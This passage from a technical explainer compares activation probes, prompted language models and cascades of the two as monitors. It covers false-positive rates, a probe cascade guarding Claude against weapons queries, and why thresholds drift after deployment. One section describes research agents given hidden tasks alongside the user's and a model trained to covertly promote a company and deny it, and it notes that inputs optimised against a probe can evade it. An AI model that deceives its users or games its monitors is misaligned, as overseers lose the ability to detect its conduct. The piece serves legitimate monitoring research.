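A simpler version has one low threshold and sends every text that scores above it to the model. Suppose the probe flags 5% of clean texts and 97% of those with the pattern. Of the million texts in the earlier example, 49,950 clean ones and 970 with the pattern go to the model. If the model flags 2% of these clean texts and 95% of those with the pattern, the cascade produces 999 false flags and about 922 true ones. Its overall false-positive rate is 0.1% and its precision is 48%, and the model, which takes more compute than the probe, runs on only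 about 5% of the texts.

The 2% in this calculation has to be measured on clean texts that the probe escalated. These resemble the pattern more than ordinary texts do, so the model's false-positive rate on ordinary text would usually be too low. A cascade also can't recover the 30 texts with the pattern that the probe didn't escalate.

On Gemini, the window probe alone had a weighted test error of 2.64%, and the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.04%. A cascade of the two had a lower error than either while sending only a small share of queries to Flash, which Kramár and colleagues give as about 8% in one place and 3% in another. Sending more than the best share raised the error again, so the probe was evidently right more often than Flash on queries outside the uncertain band. The intervals around most of these figures overlap, and the cascade results come from varying the thresholds on the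 test data, so the ranking by error is less certain than the reduction in Flash queries.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tested another rule for choosing uncertain cases. The texts with probe scores closest to the median went to the language model, and the two detectors' scores were then averaged. This worked better than either detector alone at a range of budgets, even when the language model was weaker than the probe. But half of the test examples were high-stakes, which put the median near the boundary between the classes. In traffic where one text in 1,000 has the pattern, almost all the texts nearest the median would be ordinary clean text, so a deployed cascade would need to select texts with scores near the decision threshold instead.

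### A probe cascade on Claude's traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports figures from real use of a cascade that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of all layers while the model writes its reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange. The final score weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

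The probe is trained to avoid isolated false alarms. Training averages the scores of 16 consecutive tokens, so one stray token has little effect. The loss gives most weight to positions where the probe is most confident of harm. A single confident alarm in a harmless exchange therefore incurs a large penalty, reflecting that one alarm blocks the rest of the reply. In a harmful exchange, the probe can still give low scores to an innocent opening.

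The researchers ran the cascade on production traffic for a month starting in December 2025, without letting it block anything. They compared it with three other systems.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the last generation | Production queries flagged | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
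| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. This system used an eighth as much compute as the cascade of two classifiers, mainly because the probe itself uses a negligible amount. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

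The 0.05% is the share of all queries flagged, including real attacks. Nobody labelled the traffic, so the false-positive rate wasn't measured. But if nearly all queries are clean, the share of clean queries flagged can't be much above 0.05%. The precision is also unknown. The system flags 500 of every million queries, and if 100 of those were real attacks, its precision would be 20%.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with 0.38% for the original system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that earlier figure as an increase in refusals, equal to about 19 of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. It counts conversations instead of queries and comes from an earlier period. In the newer comparison, the rate fell by less, from 0.073% for the previous generation to 0.050%. The single exchange classifier and the cascade of two classifiers both flagged less than the probe cascade, and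 the probe's main contribution was to reduce the compute required.

The attack results show the same pattern but are based on few events. The 0.005 in the last row is one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. The exact 95% interval extends to 0.028, so this test doesn't establish that the probe cascade is harder to break than the others. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did. The false-positive rate can therefore be low across all users but much higher for biologists and chemists.

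### Probe or prompted model

Instead of using a probe, a developer could ask a language model whether each text has the pattern. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared the approaches on a version of GPT-4o. The targets were harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews.

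In the prompted condition, the model answered a yes-or-no question about the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and the score was the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No". An ordinary probe read the activation at the last token of the passage. Prompted probing combined the two methods by putting the question after the passage and fitting a linear probe to the activation at the end of the prompt.

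Asking the model was a strong baseline when there was no labelled data. Prompted probing needed the fewest labels to outperform it, and ordinary probes also did so with enough labels. Probes had the largest advantage in detecting wrong answers, where every kind was far better than the model's own verdict. But prompted probing requires another pass through the model, so it loses most of a probe's savings in compute.

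Tillman and Mossing report only AUROC, so it's unclear how the methods compare at a low false-positive rate. They think they underestimated how well prompting works, because they put little effort into the prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering. For moderation, a much smaller model fine-tuned on a larger dataset matched or slightly beat their best methods.

At a fixed 1% false-positive rate, the best probe in the high-stakes study, on Llama-3.3-70B, caught 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. At a base rate of one in 1,000, precision would be about 4% for the probe and 5% for the language model, so neither could work alone if each alarm affected a user. The researchers suggest using the probe as a first filter at a false-positive rate of 20–40%. That would send at least a fifth of clean traffic to the second stage, compared with the 5.5% of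 all traffic that Anthropic's probe escalated.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues got the opposite result in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). They collected 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement the model had reason to believe was false, and trained probes on up to 152,980 of them. They then used the probes to monitor AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "No" with its score for "Yes".

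The probes were compared with a text monitor, Kimi K3, a large open model that read the agent's actions and rated how suspicious they were from 0 to 100. With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate per step, the best probe flagged more of the steps after the hidden task had begun than the text monitor did, for each of the three largest agents in both test environments. On Qwen3.5-397B, the difference was 25 to 28 percentage points. The AUROCs were much closer, at 98.7% for the best probe and 97.7% for the best text monitor in one environment, and 98.0% and 97.6% in the other.

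The comparison is limited evidence about linear probes in use. The probe with the 25-point lead isn't linear, since it also uses how activations vary together across tokens. Averages of linear probes came within 0.05 AUROC of the best design on most of the larger models but reached only 0.89 on Kimi K3, where the best designs had 0.98. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each threshold on the test steps, so the false-positive rate on those steps is 1% by construction. At that rate, an honest agent that takes 50 steps would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if steps were independent. The researchers name false positives as a possible obstacle to deployment.

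The monitors also had different inputs. Kimi K3 did not receive the agent's reasoning or system prompt, while the probe used activations that could reflect instructions in that prompt. Detecting those instructions may have helped the probe, but it would not have been enough for a high score, because the negative examples included steps from before the agent began its hidden task.

Prompting a language model is preferable to training a probe when there are few labelled examples, when there are few texts to check, or when the developer can't read the monitored model's activations. A probe is preferable when the monitored model already processes every text and running a second model on all of them would be too expensive. A few labelled texts from the intended setting can help a probe considerably. In the high-stakes study, adding 32 such texts improved the probes, and with more they did better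 than the best prompted model.

A probe can also be the only option when the text doesn't contain the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional company to some users and to deny doing so, a denial that another model could give truthfully. Their most flexible probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of up to 99.7%. A monitor that reads only the text can't tell two denials apart when the wording is the same.

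### Why the rate has to be measured again

A false-positive rate is specific to the model and clean texts used to measure it, and both change after deployment. For example, new users may ask about different topics. If short look-alikes grew from 1% to 10% of clean traffic, the overall rate of the Gemini window probe would rise from 0.76% to 1.3% with no change to the probe, assuming its rate on all other clean prompts stayed at the ordinary 0.7%.

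A small shift in scores multiplies the false-positive rate by more when the rate is low. Suppose clean scores are normally distributed and all rise by 0.3 standard deviations. A threshold that used to flag 1% of clean texts now flags 2.1%, about twice as many. One that used to flag 0.1% now flags 0.26%, about 2.6 times as many.

Anthropic's systems provide indirect evidence of such shifts. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the last-generation system and the single exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations. On production traffic, the two systems flagged 0.073% and 0.038%, both below the target and almost a factor of two apart. Tehabsim and colleagues found rates above their target when they moved thresholds from curated instructions to real users' prompts.

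A new model version changes the activations. The probes that Tsatsos transferred to successor models ranked prompts about as well as before but flagged more of the harmless ones. After an update, the developer can run a stored set of clean texts through both versions to see how much the model change alone shifts the scores, but needs fresh traffic to see whether users' inputs have changed too.

A developer can estimate the current rate without labelling all this traffic. If the pattern is rare,

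false-positive rate ≈ flag rate × share of flagged texts that are clean

Suppose a monitor flags 500 of a million texts, and people who read a random sample of 200 flagged texts find that 150 are clean. The false-positive rate is then about 0.05% × 75% = 0.0375%. The flag rate alone isn't enough to estimate the false-positive rate, because it also rises when attacks become more common. If the false-positive rate has drifted, the developer needs one set of fresh clean texts to set a new threshold and another to check it, as before the first deployment.

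Raising the threshold to restore the old false-positive rate may also lower recall. The developer can't detect this from the flagged texts, so they also have to rescore current examples of the pattern. Inputs or models optimised against a probe can lower its scores while the pattern remains.
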